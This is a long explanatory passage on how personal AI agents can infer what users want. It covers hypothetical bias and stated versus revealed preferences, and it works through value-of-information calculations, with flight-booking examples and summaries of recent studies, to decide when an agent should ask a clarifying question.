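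*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) reviewed 131 studies and found several ways to shrink the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Three of them are simple enough for an agent to use. It can warn people beforehand that most of us overstate what we would pay, convince them that their answer will have consequences, or ask afterwards how certain they are.

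Carson doubts that findings of the bias apply much to good surveys. Carson and others reviewed 616 comparisons of survey answers with estimates from behaviour, such as what people spend on travelling to a fishing spot. The survey figures averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones, so if anything they were too low. This is a weaker test than comparing answers with actual payments, because the behavioural figures are estimates too. Carson also admits that the published ratios cluster either near one or very high, which suggests that researchers publish what they expected to find.

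Carson's more useful point is that incentives affect what people say they want. People who might want a new product have a reason to say they would buy it, since that makes a launch more likely and they can still decide later. If the product is already on sale, they have a reason to sound reluctant, in the hope of a lower price. Users have less reason to mislead their own agent, since it works for them. Still, "nothing over 100 euros" can mean that the user has only 100 euros, or that they would like the agent to try hard before spending more. An agent that treats it as a hard limit will reject an otherwise perfect flight at 104 euros.

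### Can better surveys fix the problem?

After the Exxon Valdez settlement, Exxon held a conference to present research it had sponsored, which concluded overall that contingent valuation is unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for valuing oil spill damage, then appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow.

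In one survey that troubled Arrow and colleagues, people said they would pay as much to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil-filled ponds as to save 200,000. If their answers measured the value of the birds, saving more of them should have been worth at least somewhat more. Arrow and colleagues still concluded that such surveys can contain useful information, and that a court could use one as the starting point for assessing damages if it met strict conditions. The survey should put the question as a vote, remind people of other things they could spend the money on, let them decline to answer, and lean towards low estimates whenever the design left room for doubt.

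They added that no automatic correction seems possible, and that market researchers have found surveys better at measuring relative demand than absolute demand. An agent therefore can't simply divide every stated figure by 1.35. A user's answer to "Which of these two would you rather have?" probably deserves more trust than their answer to "What is this worth to you?"

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that surveys of what people would pay should pass an adding-up test. The amount people would pay to clean lake A, plus the amount they would then pay to clean lake B as well, should equal the amount they would pay to clean both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. They blamed "an absence of preferences" rather than bad questionnaires, so they doubted that better questionnaires would help much. Jerry Hausman (not the Hausman who wanted economists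 to abandon revealed preference) went further in *Contingent Valuation* (2012), calling the method hopeless and describing respondents as "essentially inventing their answers on the fly".

Carson replies that people filled in the bird questionnaire themselves, and that it also told them what share of the population was at stake. The shares ranged from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so many ecologists might have given similar answers. When another researcher repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population, people were willing to pay clearly more for the larger group. Carson also counts 30 tests in which people did respond to the size of what they were getting. In two large surveys, one in the United States and one in Australia, people valued the bigger programme almost twice as much as the smaller one.

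Carson points out that students have failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza. If people are inconsistent about pizza, the problem isn't limited to surveys about oil spills, but that doesn't make contingent valuation more reliable. It also means an agent can't assume that questions about familiar things will get consistent answers. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since Hausman edited the volume of papers from Exxon's conference and Carson worked on the government's damage claim. The OECD describes contingent valuation as still controversial after thousands of studies.

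### When the question shapes the answer

The idea that people might lack the preferences we ask them about has separate support from psychology. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered students pairs of bets such as this one:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose one bet from each pair, then later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, contradicting their choice. Far fewer chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later saw the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

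They attributed this to people approaching the two tasks differently. Someone setting a price starts from the amount they could win, here $16, and doesn't lower it enough to reflect the poor odds. Someone choosing between bets pays more attention to the chance of winning. Hypothetical bias can't explain the result, because inflating every price by the same factor wouldn't change their order.

Slovic came to argue that people often have no preference before they are asked, and that they construct one while answering, partly in response to the form of the question. Carson gives a more conventional explanation, that survey formats produce different results because they give people different incentives. That may well be true of surveys about taxes, but it seems to fit casino gamblers who overprice long shots less well, because it's hard to see what they gain by doing so.

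A personal agent could accidentally cause a preference reversal by the way it asks a question. A user might choose a cheaper early flight over a later one but, when asked how much a lie-in is worth, name a figure higher than the difference in fares. Since the agent has to book a flight, asking the user to choose between flights is closer to the decision it needs to make.

### Agents that help users make up their minds

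Drawing on research on constructed preferences, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that most agents treat the user as an expert who can answer any question about what they want. But a person buying their first hiking boots may never have heard that tread depth matters, so asking how deep it should be won't help until the agent has explained what difference it makes.

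Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from economics to describe product features. People can say what they want from a search feature, such as size or price, as soon as someone asks. With an experience feature, they need to see examples first, as many people would with a neckline. With a credence feature, they need an explanation first, since few shoppers have a preference between viscose and lyocell until someone tells them the difference. The same feature can fall into different categories for different people, so a tailor would need less help than most shoppers.

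In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them needed help with at least one feature. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so we don't know whether they would have had the same preference the next day.

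CoShop, the test that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, uses language models to simulate 300 users, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each simulated user is based on a real person's history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk with the user for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features it has formed preferences about by then. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target.

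The table gives the success rates and the average share of the user's possible preferences that had formed by the end of the conversation.

| | Clothes | Films | Books | Preferences formed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 23% |

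These are no longer the strongest models, but their failures don't seem to come from a lack of ability. When given all the user's preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini, the smallest and oldest of the commercial models here, did best on films and books, apparently because its users learned more during the conversation. GPT-5.2 often cut the conversation short to search, and a fifth of its questions asked users to confirm things they had already said. None of the models explained technical features.

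The agents did show examples, but their descriptions tended to repeat what the user already knew. When Saracay and colleagues replaced those descriptions with full catalogue entries, GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The model did worse in all three domains when it was given the user's past ratings, which suggests that a longer history may not make such conversations unnecessary.

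One reason to be careful with these results is that Saracay and colleagues sorted features into the three categories by how often each person had bought items with them, which produces some odd cases. For example, a book's author counts as a credence feature for every simulated reader, meaning that the reader needs a technical explanation before stating a preference. Real people can say whether they like Agatha Christie without one, so the test is in some ways harder than a real conversation would be.

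The other, more fundamental reason is that in CoShop the target item fixes the user's preferences in advance, and the conversation only reveals them. Slovic claimed that the conversation can change what people want. CoShop can therefore measure whether an agent teaches its user enough, but not whether it steers them. An agent that explains the merits of lyocell before it mentions viscose might get a confident answer that is largely a product of its own explanation.

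### When words and choices disagree

A user's statements sometimes conflict with the behaviour an agent observes. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied this conflict in Americans aged 19 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave most of their coins to posts from reliable sources, but they had engaged about equally with posts from reliable and unreliable sources.

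Kim and colleagues then asked 20 of them to build a news feed for an invented person, starting from the values that should guide it. These feeds put trustworthy sources at the top. They were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by popularity, but resembled it even less than a random shuffle did. Most participants found them more satisfying.

We can't tell from the study how common such a gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out the people who didn't show one. We also can't tell what the participants wanted for themselves, because they were choosing for somebody else, and most of us would give a stranger a healthier diet than our own. Two of them also wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up with a feed close to the popular one. Their stated values may have been sincere, but an agent that copied their selections would have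 missed those values.

One option in such cases is to use both kinds of evidence in a single model. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa applied this idea to transport around 1990, and economists now call it joint estimation. It uses the logit formula for noisy choice twice, with the same utilities U but a different reliability β for each source:

P(choosing a in real life) = exp(β_real × U(a)) / Σ exp(β_real × U(b))

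P(choosing a in a survey) = exp(β_survey × U(a)) / Σ exp(β_survey × U(b))

A computer then finds the utilities, and the ratio between the two βs, that make all the observed choices most likely. If people answer survey questions carelessly, β_survey comes out lower, and each survey answer has less influence on the estimated utilities.

Suppose a user's past bookings were all choices between daytime flights. They show how the user reacts to price but nothing about early mornings, so the agent also puts some hypothetical choices to the user. These invented figures are the weights it would get from each source, with β already multiplied in:

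| | Past bookings | Hypothetical choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each extra euro | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Leaving before seven | no evidence | −0.8 |

Price has half as much weight in the user's hypothetical choices (0.01 per euro) as in their real ones (0.02). If the user answered the hypothetical questions carelessly, that would also have halved the weight on early departures, leaving the ratio between the two weights unchanged. Avoiding an early start is then worth 0.8 / 0.01 = 80 euros, and the agent should pay the extra 60 euros for the 11:30 to Lisbon. But perhaps the user just took price less seriously because they weren't spending any money. Then only the price weight is off, avoiding an early start is worth 0.8 / 0.02 = 40 euros, and the agent should book the 06:10.

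To tell these explanations apart, the agent needs another feature that appears in both the hypothetical choices and the real bookings, such as a stopover. If stopovers also count half as much in the hypothetical choices, carelessness is the likelier explanation. If they count the same in both, only price differs, and the model can give it a separate weight for each source. Someone still has to decide which price weight the agent should act on. The statistics can't determine this, for the same reason that behaviour alone can't separate a person's wants from their mistakes. With money, the real bookings are the obvious candidate, but with news, many people would rather have the feed they described than the one they clicked on.

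When a person has faced a trade-off often, freely and with their own money, their choices are usually better evidence of what they want than their statements. Few people could say what an hour's sleep is worth to them, but forty bookings might show it. Statements are better evidence of things that past choices don't show, such as an employer's fare cap, an allergy that has never come up in a restaurant order, plans for a kind of trip the user has never taken, or a habit they are trying to break. Unreliable statements are less useful to an agent, but so are purchases that aren't typical of the user.

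When a user's statements and choices conflict, an agent should not automatically favor either. A user who says they prefer the train but always books a plane may keep giving in to convenience, may never have had time for the train, or may only like the idea of taking it. The statement and the bookings are the same in all three cases, but a user who only likes the idea would not want the agent to book an eleven-hour train trip.

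## When is a question worth its cost?

An agent that can't tell whether its user likes trains or only the idea of them could ask, but it can't ask about everything it doesn't know. Decision theorists handle this problem by measuring the benefit of an answer and the cost of a question in the same units. The method goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard developed it in "Information Value Theory" (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

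### What an answer is worth

Start with an agent that has to act now. For each action a, it averages the utility over the types of user θ it might be working for, weighted by its belief b(θ), and then takes the action with the highest average:

V(now) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(a, θ)

Suppose it puts a question to the user first. Each possible answer y would change its belief from b to a posterior b_y, and the agent would then take the best action for that posterior. It doesn't know which answer it will get, so it weights the results by how likely each answer is:

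V(after asking) = Σ P(y) × [max over a of Σ b_y(θ) × U(a, θ)]

The value of information is the difference between the two:

VoI = V(after asking) − V(now)

The agent should ask only if this difference outweighs the time, attention and disclosure that the question requires from the user.

In the Lisbon example, the agent estimates from two earlier bookings that there is a 0.2 chance its user cares most about sleep. Booking the 06:10 is worth 84 and booking the 11:30 is worth 68, so V(now) is 84. If the agent asks, "Would you rather save 60 euros or leave at 11:30?" and gets a reliable answer, it books the right flight for either type of user. That is worth 100, so the answer is worth 16. If asking takes away 5 points, the user is still 11 points better off on average, even though the agent's guess would have been right four times out of five.

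A cost of 5 points is fairly high for a question that takes ten seconds. The price-minded user loses 40 points by paying 60 euros more, so if they don't care when they leave, 5 points are worth about 7.50 euros to them.

Information has value here only when it changes what the agent does, which gives us another way to get the 16. There is an 80% chance that the answer confirms the flight the agent would have booked anyway. In the other 20% of cases, it moves a sleeper from a flight worth 20 to one worth 100, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

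The value rises and falls with the agent's belief:

| Chance of the sleep type | Best flight without asking | Expected utility | Value of a reliable answer |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 06:10 | 98.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.0625 | 06:10 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 06:10 | 84 | 16 |
| 1/3 | either | 73.3 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 11:30 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.875 | 11:30 | 95 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 11:30 | 98 | 2 |

With a cost of 5, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a sleeper is between 0.0625 and 0.875. The range is lopsided because wrongly booking the early flight is a worse mistake than wrongly booking the late one. The agent has to be almost 94% sure that its user cares most about price before it books the early flight without asking, but only 87.5% sure that the user is a sleeper before it books the late one. The answer is worth most when the chance of a sleeper is one in three, because the two flights then have the same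 expected value. It is worth less at even odds, although the agent is more uncertain about its user there.

Howard's own example shows more clearly that how uncertain something is differs from how much it is worth to learn it. A company is bidding for a contract. The work will cost it between $0 and $1 million, and the lowest rival bid will be between $0 and $2 million, with every amount in each range equally likely. The company does best to bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Learning its own costs in advance would add only about $10,000 to the expected profit, so it should pay no more than that to find out. Learning the rival bid would add another $281,000, which is 27 times as much, although that range is only twice as wide. Knowing the rival bid lets the company decide whether to win the contract by bidding just below it, while knowing its own costs does not.

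The value of a clairvoyant's answer is also an upper limit on the value of a user's answer, since no real source of information can be worth more than a perfect one. In the flight example the limit is 26.7, so if a question costs more than that, the agent can skip it without working out how reliable the user's answer would be.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected value of an answer is never negative before subtracting the cost of getting it. An agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, so choosing the best action after each answer must do at least as well on average. The proof assumes that the agent interprets answers correctly and that the same actions remain available. An agent that loses a restaurant table while waiting for a reply can end up worse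 off for having asked.

An answer can also change what the agent is allowed to do, so *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) tracks permissions alongside beliefs. Asking can be worthwhile even when the agent has no doubt about what the user wants, because it may still need permission to make a booking.

### When the answer might be wrong

People misread questions, reply in a hurry, or make up a preference on the spot. Suppose the user in the Lisbon example answers correctly 90% of the time, whichever type they are.

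The agent hears "price" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The chance of a sleeper then falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03, and the agent books the 06:10, with an expected utility of 97.8. It hears "sleep" with probability 0.26. The chance of a sleeper then rises to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the agent books the 11:30, with an expected utility of 87.7. Asking has an overall expected utility of 95.2, so the answer is worth 11.2 instead of 16, and the agent should still ask.

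Unreliable answers also narrow the range in which asking is worthwhile. The chance of a sleeper must now be between roughly 0.12 and 0.70, rather than between 0.0625 and 0.875. Below about 0.05, the answer has no value, because the agent would book the early flight even after hearing "sleep". That reply would more likely be a price-minded user's mistake than a real sleeper's preference.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that must tell a real change in a user's preferences from a planted memory, proves a simple rule for cases where all mistakes are equally bad. An agent should ask if its chance of being wrong exceeds the chance that the user's answer is wrong plus the cost of the question, measured as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of error and its user answers wrongly 10% of the time, it should ask only if the question costs less than a tenth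 as much as a mistake. The rule requires the user's answers to be equally reliable whichever option is correct. The paper also notes that the proof doesn't show how accurate people's answers are.

### Booking first and asking later

So far we have assumed that a wrong booking can't be changed. Suppose instead that a sleeper booked on the 06:10 can switch to the 11:30, losing 10 to the fee and the trouble. Booking the 06:10 then gives the price type 100 and the sleeper 90, for an expected utility of 98. A reliable answer beforehand could raise that only to 100, so the answer is worth 2, less than the question's cost of 5. The agent should book the 06:10 and tell the user what it assumed.

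If the user reads that message in time with probability r, booking first is worth 84 + 14r, against 95 for asking first. Asking first is therefore better when r is below about 0.79. It is also better when switching loses the user more than 25 points, however promptly they read their messages. A restaurant's no-show fee could easily make the loss that large.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this reasoning into an agent. Before it acts, it estimates how likely the user is to correct it, how much effort the correction would take and how much better its second attempt would be. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. On a small model, the agent asked fewer questions when the user could correct wrong answers, and the total number of clarifications fell even with the corrections included. The total rose for every other method they tried. One of those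 methods, which kept asking until the agent's uncertainty fell below a set level, reached 12 clarifications per conversation and gave worse answers than Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent did with 3.6.

They also tested their method on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences such as "use non-dairy milk". It satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked. That agent asked eleven times as many questions, so most of the extra ones can't have been worth much.

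### When every answer leads to the same flight

Suppose there is also a third flight to Lisbon, which leaves at 09:40 and costs 90 euros, and both types of user rate it at 100. The agent still doesn't know which type it is working for, but booking this flight is worth 100 either way. No answer from the user can improve on that, so the value of asking is zero.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this special case into a rule for testing language models. If an action is acceptable under every set of preferences that fits what the agent knows, the agent should take it. If each set allows at least one action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the agent should ask. In the paper's example, a group choosing an apartment hasn't said how it ranks two considerations. If the same apartment is best under either ranking, the agent has no reason to ask for the ranking.

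The lists can also be empty. If no apartment fits both the group's budget and its maximum commute, asking whether the group prefers a balcony or a second bathroom would waste its time, because neither answer would make an apartment available. Li and colleagues want the agent to propose the smallest change to the requirements that would, such as a slightly longer commute.

The shared-action rule requires no probabilities and can be checked exactly, but it ignores the cost of asking. Suppose both types rate the 09:40 at 96 instead of 100. It is now neither type's best flight, so an agent that accepts only the best flight finds no shared action and asks. The answer is worth at most 4 and the question costs 5, so the user would be better off if the agent booked the 09:40 without asking.

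### Choosing without probabilities

An agent in its first week with a new user may have no sensible basis for putting the chance of a sleeper at 0.2 or any other value. One option is minimax regret, where the agent picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what the user gets and the best they could have got.

| | Regret of the price type | Regret of the sleep type | Worst case |
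|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 06:10 flight | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 11:30 flight | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under this criterion, an agent that doesn't ask should book the 11:30, because the user then loses at most 40 points. Asking is better still if the answer is reliable, because the regret is then always 5 points, the penalty for asking.

To get this guarantee, the agent has to ignore everything it knows about what is likely. Suppose forty bookings have reduced the chance that the user is a sleeper to one in a thousand. A reliable answer is then worth 0.08 points, yet an agent minimising its worst regret would give up as many as 40 points to get it. Its choice also depends heavily on which types of user it considers possible. If we add a third type, who has a lunch meeting in Lisbon and rates the early flight at 100 and the late one at 0, the worst regret for the 11:30 rises to 100. The agent now prefers the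 06:10, however unlikely the lunch is.

This makes minimax regret a reasonable choice for a new user but a poor one for a user the agent knows well. Even a rough probability is usually better than none, as long as the agent didn't make it up.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

When nobody has requested help, a personal agent can act on its guess about what the user wants, ask the user, or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out how to choose among these options for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that helped people schedule meetings. He trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability that a user opening an email would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the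 user wanted one, or did nothing.

Horvitz gives each combination of action and user a utility between 0 and 1. These figures are invented:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fill it in | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, filling it in has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.5p, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.5p. Asking has 0.9 whatever p is, because the program then does the right thing, which is worth 1, but the interruption subtracts 0.1. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.8, and fill in the appointment when it is above 0.8. If the interruption subtracted more than 0.25, asking would never be best.

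Both thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else. If its utility drops from 0.5 to 0.1, LookOut should fill in the appointment without asking only when p exceeds 0.89. A missed chance to help does more harm when the user is in a rush. If only the utility of a missed chance drops from 0.5 to 0.1, LookOut should start asking once p reaches 0.11.

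Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold implies a judgement about the utilities behind it. LookOut could also do only part of a task when it was uncertain. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user take over, which is often more useful than a wrong guess or a question.

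LookOut's designers added the question as an extra option, whereas an agent in an assistance game has a reason to ask from the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward, which depends on goals that only the person knows. Because the robot does well only if the person does, it has a reason to learn what they want without being rewarded separately for learning. A question is then one more action, which the robot takes when the expected improvement in its later actions outweighs the cost. The person also has a reason to teach, perhaps by demonstrating a task slowly instead of doing it efficiently. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the usual way of training assistants, in which people rate single replies. Such ratings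 discourage clarifying questions, which look unhelpful as final replies. The paper also shows that assistance games can work on a larger scale, with an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told the design. Like any system that infers goals from behaviour, such an assistant still needs an accurate model of how people behave.

### A language model that prices its own questions

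Raiffa and Schlaifer's formula needs a list of possible users, a probability for each and a prediction of how each would answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (January 2026), in *Value of Information*, get all three from a language model. At each turn of the conversation, their agent works through the following steps:

1. It proposes a few questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. It states a probability for each thing the user might want and calculates the expected utility of its best action.
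3. For each question, it predicts how each possible user would answer, and combines these predictions into a probability for each answer.
4. It adds each imagined answer to the conversation, estimates the probabilities again and calculates how good its best action would then be.
5. It averages over the answers, then subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of the question.
6. If the best question still has a positive value, it asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

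Dong and colleagues tested this on four tasks. In the first, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess was worth 1 point. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis was worth 10 points. In the third, it saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds of flights and had to pick one of three new flights, which differed in eight features such as price and number of stops. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests that Dong and colleagues had deliberately made vague, for example by cutting "buy a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "buy a t-shirt".

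They compared the method with four simpler ones. One agent never asked, another always asked a fixed number of questions, a third decided for itself when it knew enough, and a fourth kept asking until its stated confidence reached a threshold such as 90%. The table shows the scores after subtracting a cost of 0.05 per question. For the fixed numbers and the thresholds, it shows the best setting that Dong and colleagues found. The first two tasks share a score, which amounts to ten animal games plus one diagnosis and can't exceed 20.

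| | Games, GPT-4.1 | Games, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flights, GPT-4.1 | Flights, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shopping, GPT-4.1 | Shopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fixed number | 8.30 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Model decides | 2.89 | 3.79 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Confidence threshold | 7.84 | 2.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
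| Value of information | 9.07 | 4.05 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The method clearly did better than the alternatives on the games and the flights. On shopping, almost nothing beat buying immediately, because a question improved the purchase by little more than it cost. The agent mostly asked fewer questions when they cost more. With GPT-4.1, it asked an average of 1.5 questions per flight when each cost 0.01 and 0.8 when each cost 0.05.

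Dong and colleagues report that their value-of-information agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. That count is a little generous, because a simpler method leads in five conditions in their tables, although three of those leads are small enough to call ties. The 1.36-point lead is for Gemini on the games at a cost of 0.05, but another of their tables gives a lead of only 0.26 for the same condition. Still, the alternatives had an advantage in these comparisons because their settings were chosen after the fact, while the value-of-information agent had nothing to tune.

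The method clearly lost in two cases, both with Gemini. When each question in the games cost 0.10, Gemini scored 1.38 with the method and 2.28 with a confidence threshold of 50%. At 0.20, it scored −0.96 with the method, less than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. An agent that valued its questions correctly would ask only those worth more than they cost, so asking could not lower its average score. Gemini must have overestimated how much it would learn.

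### Why a fixed confidence threshold does worse

An agent that acts only once it is, say, 90% sure can ask more questions than the decision warrants. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, such an agent had correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions but was only 55% confident, so it continued until the seventeenth to confirm a guess worth one point. By the eighth question, the value-of-information agent had calculated that the benefit of another answer did not exceed the burden of asking.

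With a patient, the same threshold made the agent stop too early. After nine questions, it was 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. With ten points at stake, the value-of-information agent valued another question at 0.70, fourteen times its cost. It continued to the thirteenth question and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

These two cases are hand-picked, but the same reasoning applies generally. Suppose a correct guess earns R points, a wrong one earns nothing, and asking one more question deducts c points but settles the matter. The agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 1 − c/R. With c at 0.05, the threshold is 95% for the animal and 99.5% for the diagnosis. Both thresholds are lower when a question doesn't settle everything, as real questions rarely do, but no single threshold can suit both tasks.

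Even one task can need two thresholds. In the Lisbon example, the agent had to be 94% sure that the user cared more about price before acting without asking, but only 87.5% sure that the user cared more about sleep. If every value in the table doubled and the question still cost 5, the thresholds would rise to about 97% and 94%. Fixed thresholds go wrong because they don't adjust to changes in the stakes or the costs. LookOut's thresholds avoided that problem as long as someone kept the utilities behind them up to date.

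### Where the calculation breaks down

The agent in the Lisbon example knew that the chance of a sleeper was 0.2. If it had put the chance at 0.03 instead, it would have valued the answer at 2.4, booked the 06:10 without asking, and left its user 11 points worse off on average. If it had believed 0.2 when the truth was 0.03, it would have asked a needless question and left the user 2.6 points worse off. A needless question can never lose the user more than the cost of asking, but failing to ask a useful one can lose far more. An agent that is unsure of its probabilities should therefore lean towards asking, at least while it has only a few decisions to make.

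There is good reason to distrust models' probabilities. Dong and colleagues compared the probabilities models stated with how often they were right, and found that the two matched reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues considered taking probabilities directly from a language model's internal scores for pieces of text, but these scores change with irrelevant details such as typos and length. Their agent instead has the model rate from 0 to 10 how well each guess about the user fits the conversation, and uses the ratings as weights. This seems to work tolerably well, but the ratings aren't strictly probabilities.

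An agent may also not know the stakes. If there is a 0.2 chance that the user is a sleeper and asking loses 5 points, the agent should ask only if the early flight would lose a sleeper more than 25 points. Nothing in "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday" indicates whether this user would lose 10 points or 80. The agent only needs to know whether the loss is above 25, and common sense about 06:10 departures may be enough for that. Common sense will help less with an unfamiliar kind of purchase. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem by testing agents on planning tasks where a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, but a personal agent has no such solver for its user's plans.

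The cost of asking is just as hard to measure. Dong and colleagues assume that every question costs the same, and they say that measuring mental effort is an open problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within that limit cost nothing, and each extra word adds to the cost. The cost also depends on what else the agent is doing. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), several tasks compete for one person's attention, so a question about one task uses time the person could have spent helping with another. Searching for the missing information takes longer but leaves that time free. The agent can also do other work while it waits for a reply, so a slow reply isn't always costly.

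The value of an answer also depends on when the agent asks. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking mid-task as a separate value-of-information problem, because the same answer can be worth less once the agent has committed to a course of action. If the agent has already bought an unchangeable 06:10 ticket, learning that the user likes to sleep in is worth nothing for this trip.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent can calculate only with possibilities it has listed. A graduate student in operations research, discussing *Value of Information: Four Examples* on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "small world" for the assumption that the model is complete and unbiased. The student adds that for a decision such as choosing a career, listing the options is probably harder than picking one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything a user might mean,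 so their agent works with five guesses at a time and can replace them during the conversation.

Suppose the real user has a lunch meeting, unlike either user in the Lisbon table. If the agent asks whether they would rather save 60 euros or leave at 11:30, they will choose the cheaper, early flight because of the meeting. The agent will book the right ticket but wrongly conclude that its user cares most about price. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" would have brought up the meeting. But an agent that has considered only price and sleep expects to learn about nothing else, so it will calculate that this open question is worth no more than asking which of the two matters.

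One crude fix is to set aside some probability for things the agent hasn't thought of. Suppose it has settled price and sleep but allows a 5% chance that something else makes both flights worthless, and that knowing about it would let the agent find a flight worth 90. An open question is then worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, and the agent doesn't ask, but at 6% the question is worth 5.4, and the agent asks. The agent couldn't determine from the user's mailbox whether 5% or 6% is the better estimate.

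## Which question should the agent ask?

So far the agent has only had to decide whether to ask one particular question. But "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday" also leaves open the seat, the luggage and the airport, and the agent could ask about each in several ways. Bayesian preference elicitation is a family of methods for choosing among these questions. The agent starts with a belief about the user's preferences, asks the question with the best score and updates its belief with the answer. It repeats this until no remaining question seems worth asking.

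### One round of questioning

The Lisbon table had only two types of user, but most people care about both price and sleep, to different degrees. Elicitation methods therefore usually describe a user by a list of weights, one for each feature of the options. In the standard version, which Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, set out for recommender systems, you multiply each feature of an option by the user's weight for it and add up the results. For the two flights, measured in euros, that gives

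U(flight) = −price − w × (1 if it leaves before seven, otherwise 0)

where w is what the user would pay to avoid the early start. The late flight costs 60 euros more, so the agent should book it if w is above 60.

The agent needs a prior over w, which usually comes from earlier users. Suppose that 20, 50, 80 and 110 euros are equally likely. It also needs a model of how people answer. If it asks, "Would you pay 60 euros more to leave at 11:30?", a user with a w of 80 will probably say yes, but might not. The logit formula for noisy choice, with the same β of 0.05 as in the earlier flight example, gives

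P(yes | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.05 × (w − 60)))

Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior for either answer:

| Value of avoiding an early start | 20 euros | 50 euros | 80 euros | 110 euros |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prior | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of answering yes | 11.9% | 37.8% | 73.1% | 92.4% |
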